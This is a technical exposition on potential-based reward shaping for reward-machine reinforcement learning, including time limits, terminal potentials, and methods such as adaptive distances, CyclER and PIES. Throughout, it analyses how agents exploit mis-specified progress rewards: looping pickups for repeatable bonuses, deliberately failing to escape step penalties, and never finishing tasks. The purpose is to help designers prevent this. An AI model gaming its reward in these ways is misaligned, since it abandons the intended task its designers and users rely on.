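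The positive reward can still mislead a learner early in training. Consider a Q-learner with Φ = −v, initial estimates of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first time it breaks a decoration without coffee, its estimate for that action rises to 0.45, while a first ordinary step raises the estimate for that step to only 0.045. The agent will go back to the decoration until its other estimates rise to match.

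### Different potentials for good and bad endings

Giving the broken state a low potential to discourage breaking decorations can change the best policy, as the following example shows. Route A takes five steps and delivers the coffee with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the agent breaks a decoration on the fifth step. Route B takes seven steps and always succeeds. The table gives the value of each route for γ = 0.9, leaving out −Φ(u0), which is the same for both.

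| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.9 × 0.9^4 = 0.590 | 0.9^6 = 0.531 |
| Effect of Φ(broken) = −2 | 0.1 × 0.9^5 × (−2) = −0.118 | 0 |
| Total | 0.472 | 0.531 |

The task as written favours route A, but the agent now learns route B. In this example, any potential below −1 for the broken state has this effect. A positive potential can instead make breaking a decoration the best choice. If the broken state has a potential of 1 and a decoration is next to the starting cell, breaking it on the first step is worth 0.9, more than either route.

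A designer may prefer the safer route, because the original reward does not penalize a broken decoration more than a failure to deliver. If so, the penalty belongs in the reward machine. A potential of −2 on the broken state has the same effect as a reward of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 on the edges into it. If the designer puts −1.8 on those edges and keeps the potential at 0, route B is better in both the shaped and unshaped problems.

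Value iteration over the machine gives the same potentials with or without this penalty, because it takes the best edge out of each state and so ignores edges that lead to failure. With Φ = −v, breaking a decoration without coffee would then give a total reward of −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9.

### A potential on the accepting state

A distance formula such as |U| − d(u) gives the accepting state the highest potential. Unless the program sets this potential to 0, shaping adds γΦ(goal) to the reward for completing the task. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(goal) = 1, a completion reward of 1 becomes 1.9, ignoring the Φ(u) that shaping subtracts at every step.

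This is harmless if the only reward is for completion and all other endings have potential 0, because it then only rescales the reward for success, like the constant c that Camacho and colleagues allow in goal states.

The larger reward matters when the agent has to weigh it against something else. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 0.1, standing still has no penalty, and the agent is carrying the coffee eight steps from the office. After discounting, the penalties for the trip total 0.57 and the reward for delivery is 0.48, so the agent should stay where it is. A potential of 1 on the goal raises the discounted reward to 0.91, so the agent delivers the coffee instead.

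The same problem can occur when there are several completion rewards, even if all accepting states have the same potential. Suppose the agent can deliver a coffee on step 4 for a reward of 1 or a parcel on step 10 for a reward of 2, and either delivery ends the episode. After discounting, the coffee is worth 0.73 and the parcel 0.77, so the parcel is the better choice. With a potential of 1 on both accepting states, the rewards become 1.9 and 2.9. The coffee is then worth 1.39 and the parcel 1.12, so the agent delivers the coffee.

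The environment can also end an episode while the reward machine is still in a non-final state, for instance when a robot falls over. The pseudocode of Toro Icarte and colleagues allows for this by ending the episode when either the environment state or the automaton state is terminal. But a potential computed from the machine alone does not account for the fall, so the program has to replace Φ(u') with 0 on that step, even though u' normally has a non-zero potential.

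### Time limits

Most training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, N. Applying the usual shaping formula on the last step leaves γ^N Φ(u_N) in the return, so the agent is rewarded according to the state it is in when time runs out.

For example, if the potential is 4 − d (2 without coffee and 3 with it) and the limit is 20 steps, an agent that picks up the coffee and keeps it until the end has 0.9^20 × 3 = 0.36 left over. An agent that delivers on step 12 earns 0.31 and has nothing left over, because the goal has potential 0. Keeping the coffee is therefore better unless the agent can deliver it by step 10.

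Negative potentials have the opposite effect. With Φ = −v, an agent that still holds the coffee when time runs out loses 0.12. If it cannot reach the office in time, it gets a higher return by breaking a decoration first, because the broken state has potential 0.

There are two consistent ways to handle the time limit. The first is to treat it as a real ending. Grześ recommends setting the potential to 0 in the state where a run stops, while keeping that state's usual potential in runs that pass through it. In the planning experiments of Camacho, Chen and colleagues, a compulsory last action that subtracted the remaining potential had the same effect. Every run's shaped return is then its task return minus Φ(u_0), so shaping preserves the ranking of policies by their task return within the limit.

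The second treats the limit as only an interruption. The learner keeps the potential of the last state and bootstraps from that state, adding its estimate of future return, γ max Q(s', u', a'), as on any other step. The Q-values for the shaped problem contain −Φ(u'), so this estimate cancels the γΦ(u') in the shaping term. This preserves the optimal policies of the task without a time limit.

The two problems can have different optimal policies. If route A succeeded with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would be worth 0.525, and route B would be slightly better at 0.531. But with a limit of six steps, route B never delivers, so only route A earns any reward.

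When the time limit counts as a real ending, an agent with three steps left may need to act differently from one with thirty, and the same step earns a different shaping reward if it is the last. The agent's state therefore has to include the number of steps left for the reward to be Markovian, but bootstrapping at the limit does not require this addition to the state.

Errors arise when a program mixes the two methods. Suppose the agent has the coffee on its last permitted step and does not deliver it. The potential is 3 before and after the step, γ is 0.9, and the best continuation from the next state is worth 0.5 in task reward. A correct shaped estimate for the next state is then 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The table shows the target of the Q-learning update for each combination. The last column adds back the potential of 3 to give the value of the step in task reward.

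| Potential of the last state | Bootstrapping | Target | Implied task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | −2.55 | 0.45 |
| Set to 0 | No | −3 | 0 |
| Kept | No | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Set to 0 | Yes | −5.25 | −2.25 |

The first value is correct for the task without a limit, and the second is correct if the episode really ends there. The last two are wrong for both problems, and no policy in the coffee task can earn either amount.

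This error still matters in long episodes. Toro Icarte and colleagues' running robot has a limit of 1,000 steps and a reward machine with no terminal states. If γ is 0.99, γ^1000 is about 0.00004, so a leftover potential hardly affects the return from the start of the episode. But the update on the last step contains the full error of γΦ(u'), and later updates carry it back to earlier states.

This also explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Grześ reports that Eck and colleagues proved invariance only as the planning horizon goes to infinity. Their analysis keeps the potential at the horizon, and the effect of that potential on the return shrinks as the horizon grows. Setting the potential there to 0 gives exact invariance at any horizon.

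### When a planner needs the leftover potential

Keeping the potential at the edge of the search can help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because it serves as an estimate of what lies beyond the edge. If the planner set every potential there to 0, all the shaping terms would cancel and it would choose the same moves as without shaping.

R-max, a learning algorithm that builds a model of the environment, is a similar case. It treats state-action pairs the agent has not tried often enough as unknown and assigns them the highest possible return, which encourages the agent to explore them. Its planned runs stop at the first unknown state. Grześ shows that shaping has no effect on exploration if unknown states have potential 0, however informative the other potentials are.

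Grześ also proves that R-max remains optimistic if unknown states have non-negative potentials and known final states have potential 0. Asmuth and colleagues had earlier required the potential to be at least as high as the optimal value everywhere, which he traces to an extra term in their formula. For an automaton potential, the non-negativity condition favours the positive sign. With Φ = +v, unknown states with coffee have a higher potential than unknown states without it. With Φ = −v, the potentials of unknown states are negative, and the proof does not apply.

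### Ending the episode on failure or letting it run on

A designer can end the episode when the agent breaks a decoration, or let the process continue in an absorbing failure state, which the machine never leaves. If the failure state has potential 0 and the agent receives no further reward there, each policy has the same return in both versions.

The versions differ if the failure state has a non-zero potential. With Φ(broken) = −2 and γ = 0.9, the shaping reward for entering the state includes the term 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. If the episode ends there, this penalty remains. If the process runs forever, each further step adds a shaping reward of −1.8 + 2 = 0.2, and these rewards have a discounted total of 1.8, which cancels the penalty. An absorbing failure state can therefore have any finite potential, provided the process continues forever or the learner bootstraps when it stops.

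If the episode continues for only a few steps after the failure and the learner does not bootstrap, part of the penalty remains. In the two-route example, route B still looks better if the episode stops up to six steps after the failure. If it stops later, the remaining penalty is small enough that route A looks better again.

Even without shaping, a task in which penalties continue after failure differs from one in which failure ends the episode. Suppose that every step, including standing still, carries a penalty of 0.1, and that the agent has the coffee and is nine steps from the office. Delivering is worth −0.18. If breaking a nearby decoration ends the episode, breaking it is worth −0.1, so the agent should break it. If the penalties continue after the failure, breaking it is worth −1 and delivering is better. Shaping preserves the optimal policy of whichever version the designer has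 written, even if that policy is to fail deliberately.

Ending the episode on failure saves steps in which the agent can no longer succeed. It also avoids a problem with optimistic initial values. If all Q-values start at 2, including those of an absorbing failure state, then with Φ = −v the first update for breaking a decoration without coffee has a target of 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, while an ordinary step has a target of 0.09 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.89. The agent therefore favours breaking decorations until it learns that no reward follows. Fixing the Q-values of absorbing failure states at 0 also avoids this.

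An agent that replays each step from every automaton state can still learn from the steps after a failure. The episode must also continue after a failure when the machine combines several tasks, because an agent that has failed one task may still be able to complete another.

### Checking an implementation

A programmer can test the handling of endings before any long training run:

1. List every way in which an episode can end: acceptance, failure, a terminal state of the environment and the time limit. Check that the code can tell the time limit from the others. A single "done" signal for all four is not enough if the learner is supposed to bootstrap at the limit.
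2. Look up the next potential that the code uses on the last step of each kind of episode. It should be 0 for every real ending. Pseudocode can be misleading here. Müller and Kudenko define their potential as 0 in terminal states, but their pseudocode takes the next potential directly from the learned model without this exception.
3. Apply the telescoping check described earlier to one episode of each kind. The sum should be −Φ(u_0) after a real ending, which is 0.9 in the coffee task with Φ = −v. At a time limit, it should be −Φ(u_0) if the code treats the limit as an ending, and γ^N Φ(u_N) − Φ(u_0) if it bootstraps.
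4. Set every Q-value to a conspicuous number such as 1,000 and compute the update target for the last step of each episode. With γ = 0.9, the target should be close to 900 if the learner bootstraps and close to 0 if it does not.
5. If the learner replays steps from other automaton states, check the ending separately for each one. When the agent delivers the coffee, the real episode ends, but the same move replayed from the no-coffee state is a self-loop and needs bootstrapping. When the agent enters the office without coffee, the real episode continues, but the move replayed from the coffee-held state ends in the goal.
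6. Build a small grid with known transition probabilities, at least one failure state and a cost for each move. Solve it by value iteration with and without shaping. In every non-final product state (s, u), the optimal value without shaping minus the optimal value with shaping should equal Φ(u), up to rounding error.

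## Progress rewards that are not potential differences and how they get exploited

Reward code often assigns numbers directly to the edges of the automaton without defining a potential. The guarantee still holds if these numbers are the differences of some potential. Otherwise, the agent may find a way to collect the rewards without doing the task.

### A test for rewards on automaton edges

The self-loops show which case applies. Most reward machines have a self-loop on every non-final state, because most steps in the environment do not advance the task. Let F(u, u') be the extra reward on the edge from u to u', not counting the task reward. If F comes from a potential, a self-loop pays γΦ(u) − Φ(u), so the potential can only be

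Φ(u) = −F(u, u) / (1 − γ)

The test has two steps:

1. Compute Φ(u) from this formula for every non-final state, and set Φ to 0 in the final states.
2. Check that every other edge pays γΦ(u') − Φ(u).

No potential over the automaton states can produce the scheme if any edge has a different reward, or if two self-loops on one state have different rewards, for instance because the agent is rewarded for visiting the office without coffee. This test follows from the shaping formula but is not a published result.

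With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.2 for every step that ends with coffee in hand is not a potential difference. The self-loop rewards are 0 without coffee and 0.2 with it, which would require potentials of 0 and −2. The reward would then have to be 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8 for picking up coffee and 2 for delivering it, but the actual rewards are 0.2 and 0. The rewards computed earlier from 4 − d are potential differences. Their self-loop rewards of −0.2 and −0.3 give potentials of 2 and 3, and the pickup reward of 0.7 equals 0.9 × 3 − 2.

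So for γ below 1, a scheme that rewards progress and gives 0 on self-loops is never potential-based. If every self-loop gives 0, every potential is 0, and then every other edge must also give 0. This does not change if the potential also depends on the environment state. If the agent can leave a cell and come back in k steps without changing u, the scheme gives no reward for the loop. By the cycle identity, potential-based shaping would give (γ^k − 1)Φ(s, u), so Φ(s, u) must be 0.

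This rules out the most obvious way of rewarding progress, which is still in use. *RLAF* (2025) mainly learns a reward from comparisons between runs, but it also describes a variant in which the automaton's transitions provide "minimal positive increments". When the learner discounts future rewards, that variant is potential-based only if it also penalizes self-loops.

A scheme that fails the test may still be harmless, but the designer has to examine the environment to find out. For example, the one-off coffee bonus is harmless in an office with a single coffee machine.

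When γ = 1, the formula divides by zero, because every potential gives a shaping reward of 0 on self-loops. The designer can instead work backwards from the final states, setting Φ(u) = Φ(u') − F(u, u') along one path from each state, and then check the remaining edges.

### Dropping the discount factor

Accidentally omitting γ in the code gives F = Φ(u') − Φ(u). In the coffee task, if the coffee-held state has a potential of 1 and the goal has a potential of 0, delivering the coffee earns a task reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −1, for a total of 0. Waiting also earns 0 on every step, so the agent has no reason to deliver. If the coffee-held state has a potential of 2, delivering earns a total of −1, and the agent prefers never to deliver.

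With the correct formula, the penalties for waiting forever add up to the penalty for the delivery step. The undiscounted formula still penalizes delivery but not waiting.

The slip is still harmful when the discount factor γ is close to 1. An agent next to the office chooses between 1 − Φ(u1) for delivering and 0 for waiting forever, and neither amount depends on γ.

Giving the goal the highest potential makes the agent deliver the coffee, but the shaping can still distort its route. Suppose the differences are undiscounted and the potentials are 0 for no coffee, 1 for coffee held and 2 for the goal. The agent then receives 1 for the pickup and 2 for the delivery, including the task reward. In the office with two coffee machines, using the nearer one (coffee on step 4, delivery on step 14) gives a discounted return of 1.24. Using the farther one (coffee on step 8, delivery on step 12) gives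 only 1.11, although it is better under the task reward alone.

*RewardFlow* (2026) trains language-model agents with the undiscounted difference in potential. It builds a graph of the states the agent has visited, estimates a potential for each, and rewards each action with the new state's potential minus the old state's. The paper contrasts this with the discounted form. The two formulas are the same for a learner that does not discount (γ = 1), so anyone copying the scheme should check the learner's γ first.

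### Bonuses that the agent can repeat

Suppose the agent can also put the coffee down, which takes the machine back to the no-coffee state, and gets a bonus of 0.5 for every pickup. If it can pick up coffee every four steps, starting now, its return at γ = 0.9 is

0.5 / (1 − 0.9^4) = 1.45

An agent that picks up coffee once and delivers it five steps later earns 0.5 + 0.9^5 = 1.09. The best policy is therefore to keep picking up coffee and putting it down forever. The designer can avoid this by keeping the bonus below about 0.31, but that limit depends on the distances in the building and on γ, and falls as the office gets farther away.

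A potential of 0.56 for the coffee-held state and 0 for the no-coffee state gives the same 0.5 reward for a pickup, but the agent loses all of it by the time it is without coffee again, so it gains nothing by repeating the pickup.

### Progress rewards that replace the task reward

A bonus can mislead the agent even if it can collect it only once. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng show this for two reward functions of their own in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, the method that Bahrpeyma classes as reward replacement. Their example is a grid in which the agent has to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, and must not touch a yellow one. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and γ is 0.9. They compare three policies:

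- "Blue only" reaches the blue flag on step 10 but cannot get to the orange flag in time.
- "Both flags" takes the orange flag on step 16 and the blue flag on step 20, which completes the task.
- "Yellow" goes straight to the yellow flag on step 5 and fails.

The weighted distance to acceptance is 2 at the start, 1 after either flag and 0 at the end. The progression reward gives the drop in distance on each edge, so each flag earns 1. The hybrid reward multiplies these rewards by 1 − η and subtracts η times the current distance on every self-loop. With η = 0.1, each flag earns 0.9, and each self-loop earns −0.2 before the first flag and −0.1 after it.

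The table gives the return of each policy. The rows with a completion reward are not in the published example, and the last two rows are for the adaptive method described below.

| Reward | Blue only | Both flags | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Progression plus 1 for completion | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Hybrid | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |
| Hybrid plus 1 for completion | −1.15 | −1.20 | −0.69 |
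| Adaptive progression | 0.39 | 13.85 | 0 |
| Adaptive hybrid | −0.52 | 12.97 | −0.35 |

Under the progression reward, the best of the three policies is the one that never finishes, while under the hybrid reward it is the one that fails as quickly as possible. Kwon and colleagues suggest that one potential reason for both results is that the distances may not reflect how hard each transition is in the environment, but the two reward functions go wrong in different ways.

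The progression reward fails because it replaces the task reward. The last flag earns the same as the first, and completing the task earns nothing further. If we add back a completion reward of 1, the policy that finishes earns 0.476 and the one that does not earns 0.387, so the order is correct again without changing the distances. This works only because the bonuses are small enough. If each flag earned 3 instead of 1, "blue only" would again earn slightly more.

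A completion reward of 1 does not fix the hybrid reward, because the agent can still escape the self-loop penalties by touching the yellow flag, which ends the episode. By the test above, penalties of 0.2 and 0.1 correspond to potentials of 2 and 1. A scheme with those potentials would penalize the agent by 2 for touching the yellow flag, but the hybrid reward has no such penalty. Finishing would be the best of the three policies only if the completion reward exceeded about 4.8.

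Adjusting η does not help either, because no value makes finishing the task the best policy. Kwon and colleagues note that a larger η leaves failing as the best policy, and that a smaller one brings back the progression reward. Below an η of about 0.045, "blue only" becomes the best of the three.

### Adaptive distances

Kwon and colleagues respond by changing the distances during training. After every N episodes, they measure how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is below a threshold, they find the automaton state closest to acceptance that the current policy reaches, and add a constant θ to the distance of that state and every other state at least as far from acceptance. The reward for an edge then becomes the larger of the original drop in distance and the new one.

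In the flag example, suppose the agent has learned "blue only" and θ is 100. The distances become 102 at the start and 101 after one flag, and the accepting state stays at 0. The agent still earns 1 for the first flag but now earns 101 for the second, so the policy that finishes is worth 0.9^15 + 101 × 0.9^19 = 13.85. The hybrid version also divides η by θ on each update, which shrinks the self-loop penalties relative to the rewards.

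In this example, the update amounts to a completion reward of 100, although about 0.35 would have been enough for the progression reward. The update has an advantage over a fixed completion reward when the task cannot be completed. If the agent is stuck at an early stage, the update adds the extra reward to the next stage, which may be attainable even if acceptance is not.

Their theorem states that after finitely many updates, some optimal policy for the current reward gets as close to acceptance as any policy can. The proof needs θ to be larger than

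σ / (p γ^(H−1))

where σ is the difference in return between the current best policy and a policy that gets closer, p is the probability of the run on which it does so, and H is the maximum length of an episode. In the flag example this is about 0.6. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, θ would have to be about 23,000 times σ/p, although this is a worst case in which the progress comes on the very last step. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the optimal policy between updates.

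The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it ranks a policy by the closest automaton state the policy can reach, however unlikely. A policy that completes the task in 1% of episodes therefore ranks as high as one that completes it in 99%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer the more reliable policy or the faster one.

### How the adaptive rewards compared with shaped reward machines

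Kwon and colleagues tested their rewards in four environments: an office grid where the agent fetches coffee and mail, a taxi grid, a box of floating balls that the agent must touch in order, and the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. Each environment had deterministic, noisy and infeasible versions. In the infeasible version, the agent could not reach some subgoal, such as a blocked office. The baselines were three learning algorithms for reward machines, all with potential-based shaping, and a naive scheme that gives a reward of 1 for any edge that reduces the distance. Only two of the reward-machine algorithms ran on HalfCheetah. They trained each method ten times per setting.

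Agents trained with the adaptive rewards generally reached a better policy sooner, and the adaptive hybrid reward did best overall. On HalfCheetah the naive scheme did about as well. The five subgoals in that task are evenly spaced along a line, so a reward of 1 for each is already a fair measure of progress.

The noisy office was the one exception among the feasible tasks, because two of the shaped reward-machine algorithms did better there. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their agent settled on the closer coffee machine, which made the rest of the trip longer. A one-off bonus causes the same fault in the office with two coffee machines, and potential-based shaping rules it out for an optimal policy.

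The largest differences came in the infeasible environments, where the baselines failed to learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to equal potentials in good and bad terminal states, but there is a simpler reason. If a reward machine gives reward only for completion and the task cannot be completed, every policy has a task return of 0. Potential-based shaping then shifts all the returns by the same amount, so every policy is optimal and a policy-invariant method has no better policy to learn. The evaluation, however, gave a reward of 1 for each subgoal, an objective missing from the baselines' training reward.

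A fairer comparison would put the subgoal rewards into the reward machine and then shape it. Kwon and colleagues tried this only in the deterministic versions of the office and taxi tasks, where all three reward-machine algorithms got worse. They suggest that the added rewards became harmful because shaping with Φ = −v gives a positive reward for entering a failure state. The arithmetic supports this explanation if the program recomputed the potentials with the added rewards. For a task with three stages that each give a reward of 1, value iteration with γ = 0.9 gives a value of 2.71 at the start, compared with 0.81 when only the last stage is rewarded. Hitting an obstacle on the first step would then give a reward of 2.71, almost as much as completing three subgoals. Using Φ = v would avoid this, but they do not report testing it. They also report no such comparison for the infeasible environments,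 where partial rewards matter most.

The method also adds settings that a designer has to tune. In two infeasible environments, the agent learned well once θ was large enough (2,000 to 10,000), but longer intervals between updates slowed learning. In feasible versions of the same environments, longer intervals helped because the agent had more time to learn before the reward changed. Kwon and colleagues recommend self-loop penalties of 0.001 or 0.0001 per step, so that they do not outweigh the rewards for progress.

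### When partial completion is worth something

Many designers would rather have an agent that fetches the coffee and then gets stuck than one that does nothing. The sparse task reward gives both agents the same return, and policy-invariant shaping doesn't change how they rank, so a designer who prefers the first agent has to change the objective.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, do so deliberately. They train language models to carry out long computer tasks, such as repairing a damaged database, in which the agent edits files and finally submits its work. Each task has a graph of stages with prerequisites, much like an automaton without cycles. A program compares the agent's files with the known correct result after every turn and computes a potential between 0 and 1. The agent receives the change in potential, multiplied by 0.25, and a reward of 1 if its submission passes.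 They use no discounting, so the changes add up and the total for an attempt is

1 if it passes + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

Potential-based shaping would set the final potential to 0, but Hu and colleagues keep it so that an attempt that gets halfway earns more than one that gets nowhere. A single passing attempt still earns 1.25, and a failing one earns at most 0.25.

A particular reason for this is their learning algorithm, which makes a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time and a group has eight attempts, 66% of the groups contain no success. With only the reward for passing, all the attempts in such a group get the same score and the agent learns nothing from them. A final potential of 0 would also give every failed attempt the same total, whereas the leftover potential lets their totals differ.

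The ranking of single attempts does not carry over to policies that succeed only some of the time. Suppose one policy passes in 10% of attempts and achieves nothing in the rest, for an average reward of 0.125. Another never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.9, for an average reward of 0.225. The agent then prefers the policy that never completes the task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible and derive a bound on when they occur.

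In the ablation with a 9-billion-parameter model, the average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.25 before training to 0.29 with the progress reward, and stayed at 0.25 with the reward for passing alone. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 0.06 to 0.11. The reported fractions imply 18 tasks, so the increase is one task, which is weak evidence of an improvement in full completion.

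Another variant rewarded the potential itself on every turn instead of its change. The average score was again 0.29, but the attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of context before submitting anything. We would expect this from a reward for being in a good state, like the 0.2 per step for holding coffee. However, the variant also gave each action credit only for its immediate reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding the potential itself.

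A designer can give partial credit and keep policy invariance by putting the partial credit on the reward machine's edges as task reward, then adding potential-based shaping to speed up learning. The shaping preserves the optimal policies of the machine with partial credit. The designer still has to choose the amounts of partial credit so that finishing is worth more than stopping halfway, which depends on how long each stage takes, as the flag example shows.

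### Rewards that cycles cannot multiply

Some schemes give up the potential form but prevent the agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly. Lacerda and colleagues reward a drop in distance on the edge from u to u' only if the automaton cannot return from u' to u. Each rewarded edge can then be taken at most once in a run, which keeps the total bonus finite.

The rule stops the agent from repeatedly picking up coffee and putting it down, because the pickup edge lies on a cycle and so gives no reward. But it also removes the reward for real progress whenever the agent can undo that progress. In a patrol task, every edge lies on a cycle, so no edge gives any reward. The rule doesn't help with the two coffee machines either, because there the agent goes wrong after a single bonus.

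*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and rewards progress along cycles. Its method, CyclER, is for tasks that never end, such as repeatedly visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. The automaton for such a task accepts any run that visits an accepting state infinitely often.

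Before training, CyclER lists all the routes from the start to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next, leaving out those with detours. Each edge of a route with |c| edges gives a reward of 1/|c|, so a complete route gives 1 in total. The agent gets this reward only once per edge until it next visits an accepting state, so going back and forth between two automaton states gives no extra reward. The agent's state includes a list of the edges it has already used.

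CyclER selects which route to reward after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent has visited red and then green but not yet yellow. One route to acceptance has two edges, red and then yellow and green at the same time, and the agent has completed 1/2 of it. Another has three edges, red, green and yellow in turn, and the agent has completed 2/3 of it. CyclER rewards the agent according to the second route. This avoids the problem of a shortest path that is impossible in the environment, because the agent can only ever receive a fraction of that route's total reward. But the reward for a step then depends on what the agent does later, which a potential over states would not allow.

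The guarantee concerns the task itself, not the optimal policies of some other reward. Shah and colleagues discount by the number of visits to accepting states, not by time. A run that satisfies the task forever then earns 1/(1 − γ), and partial progress after the last accepting visit adds less than 1. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 against less than 1, so partial progress hardly matters. They prove that (1 − γ) times the expected return differs from the probability of satisfying the task by at most ε, provided that γ is at least

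(1 − ε)^(1/(M+1))

Here M is a bound on how late a failing run can still visit an accepting state. For ε = 0.05 and M = 100, γ must be at least 0.9995. A designer usually does not know M, and for some tasks no such bound exists.

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three continuous environments that also gave a reward unrelated to the task. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run.

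| Method | Coloured regions | Robot visiting zones | Robot pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Unshaped task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unshaped, without the separate reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Without shaping, the agent ignored the task and collected the separate reward. In the first environment, it collected more than twice as much of that reward as the CyclER agent did. In the two robot environments, CyclER also used measurements of how close the agent was to each region or button, so the gain there does not come from the automaton alone. Two other methods that used such measurements never reached an accepting state. CyclER helps little when a task has few stages, and the list of routes can become long in a large automaton.

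In *RECREG*, one of the safe-learning algorithms converged to a suboptimal policy with shaping based on shortest-path distance and to an optimal one with cycle-based shaping. The paper presents both kinds of shaping as potential-based. However, a reward given only once per edge, with none on self-loops, would fail the test at the start of this section, so calling the cycle-based rewards potential-based does not establish that they preserve the optimal policy.

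### Converting an arbitrary bonus into a potential

A designer may know which actions to encourage without knowing a potential that encourages them. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to let the agent learn the potential from the bonus. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second table Φ(s, a), which predicts the discounted sum of future bonuses with the sign reversed. It then receives the shaping term

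F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

using the latest estimates. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s', a') on average, so F equals the original bonus on average. They argued that shaping shifts the optimal Q-values only by the initial value of Φ, and that starting Φ at 0 therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

One test of the conversion used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. When the bonus was added directly, the agent got worse over time because it could keep earning the bonus by stepping right and then back left. With the converted bonus, the agent learned the task faster than with no bonus. The conversion also sped up learning in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

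The guarantee was wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the shift is the current value of Φ, not its initial value. The original formula is correct only for the first state and action of a run. Since Φ depends on the action, the shift can change which action looks best.

Suppose the agent in the coffee task stands next to the office holding the coffee, γ is 0.9, and the bonus is 0.2 for every step that ends with coffee in hand. If the agent waits forever, Φ converges to −2 for waiting and 0 for delivering. The shaping term for waiting is then 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, which is the same bonus that the conversion was meant to make safe. The agent keeps waiting because waiting forever returns 2 and delivering returns only 1.

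Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with a bonus for moving away from the goal. The agent with the converted bonus never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful bonuses, so the flaw had not shown up.

The correction adds the current Φ(s, a) to the Q-value when the agent chooses an action. In the coffee example, the agent then compares 2 − 2 = 0 for waiting with 1 + 0 = 1 for delivering, and delivers. On the small grid, the corrected agent found the shortest route despite the bad bonus. With a good bonus, however, it learned more slowly than an agent with no bonus. As the agent collects positive bonuses, Φ keeps falling, so the current Φ it adds back is lower than the Φ in earlier shaping terms, and the agent undervalues the encouraged actions.

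Behboudian and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and a separate table Φ from the bonus. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. The bonus guides the agent's early exploration, and once ξ is 0 the agent acts on the task reward alone. PIES found the shortest route with the bad bonus and sped up learning with good ones, in the small grid, the large grid and the cart task.

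The number of episodes over which ξ falls is hard to choose. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used the values that worked best, which were 5 episodes for the bad bonus and 50 for the good one. A designer does not usually know in advance whether a bonus is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a fixed schedule wastes samples on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon.

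## Potentials over learned, uncertain or changing automata

The original guarantee requires the automaton and potentials to stay fixed throughout training. In practice, a program may revise the potentials as it learns more about the task, the agent may have to learn the automaton from experience, or unreliable sensors may leave the agent unsure which automaton state it is in.

### Potentials that change over time

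Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the fixed-potential theorem to potentials that change during learning. Write Φ(u, t) for the potential of u at time t. If the agent arrived in u at time t and arrives in u' at time t', their shaping term is

F = γΦ(u', t') − Φ(u, t)

On arriving in u', the agent receives γΦ(u', t'). The next step's shaping reward subtracts Φ(u', t'), using the same value of Φ even if the program has since revised the potential of u'. The terms then cancel as before, and the shaped return is the task return minus Φ(u_0, t_0), the potential of the starting state at the start of the episode. As with fixed potentials, the potential must be 0 at the end of any episode that terminates.

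A program that looks up both potentials again at every step breaks this rule. Suppose the agent picks up coffee and delivers it on the next step, with γ = 0.9. The coffee-held state has a potential of 1 at the pickup, and the program raises it to 2 before the delivery. All other potentials are 0.

| | Potential held at the visit | Potential looked up again |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping for the pickup | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
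| Shaping for the delivery | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Discounted total | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 |

The remainder is γ times the old potential minus the new one, here −0.9. It penalises the agent for holding coffee when the potential is revised. If the potential had fallen instead, the agent would have gained reward. Revising potentials only between episodes avoids the problem, because each episode then uses a single version.

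Before this result, some researchers believed that an agent could not converge until its potentials did. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potentials to converge, and they demonstrated this with random potentials that never do. *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) cautions that the Q-values are not guaranteed to converge in that case. The two claims are compatible because the correct shaped Q-values are Q − Φ(u, t). When the potential changes, these values change by the same amount for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

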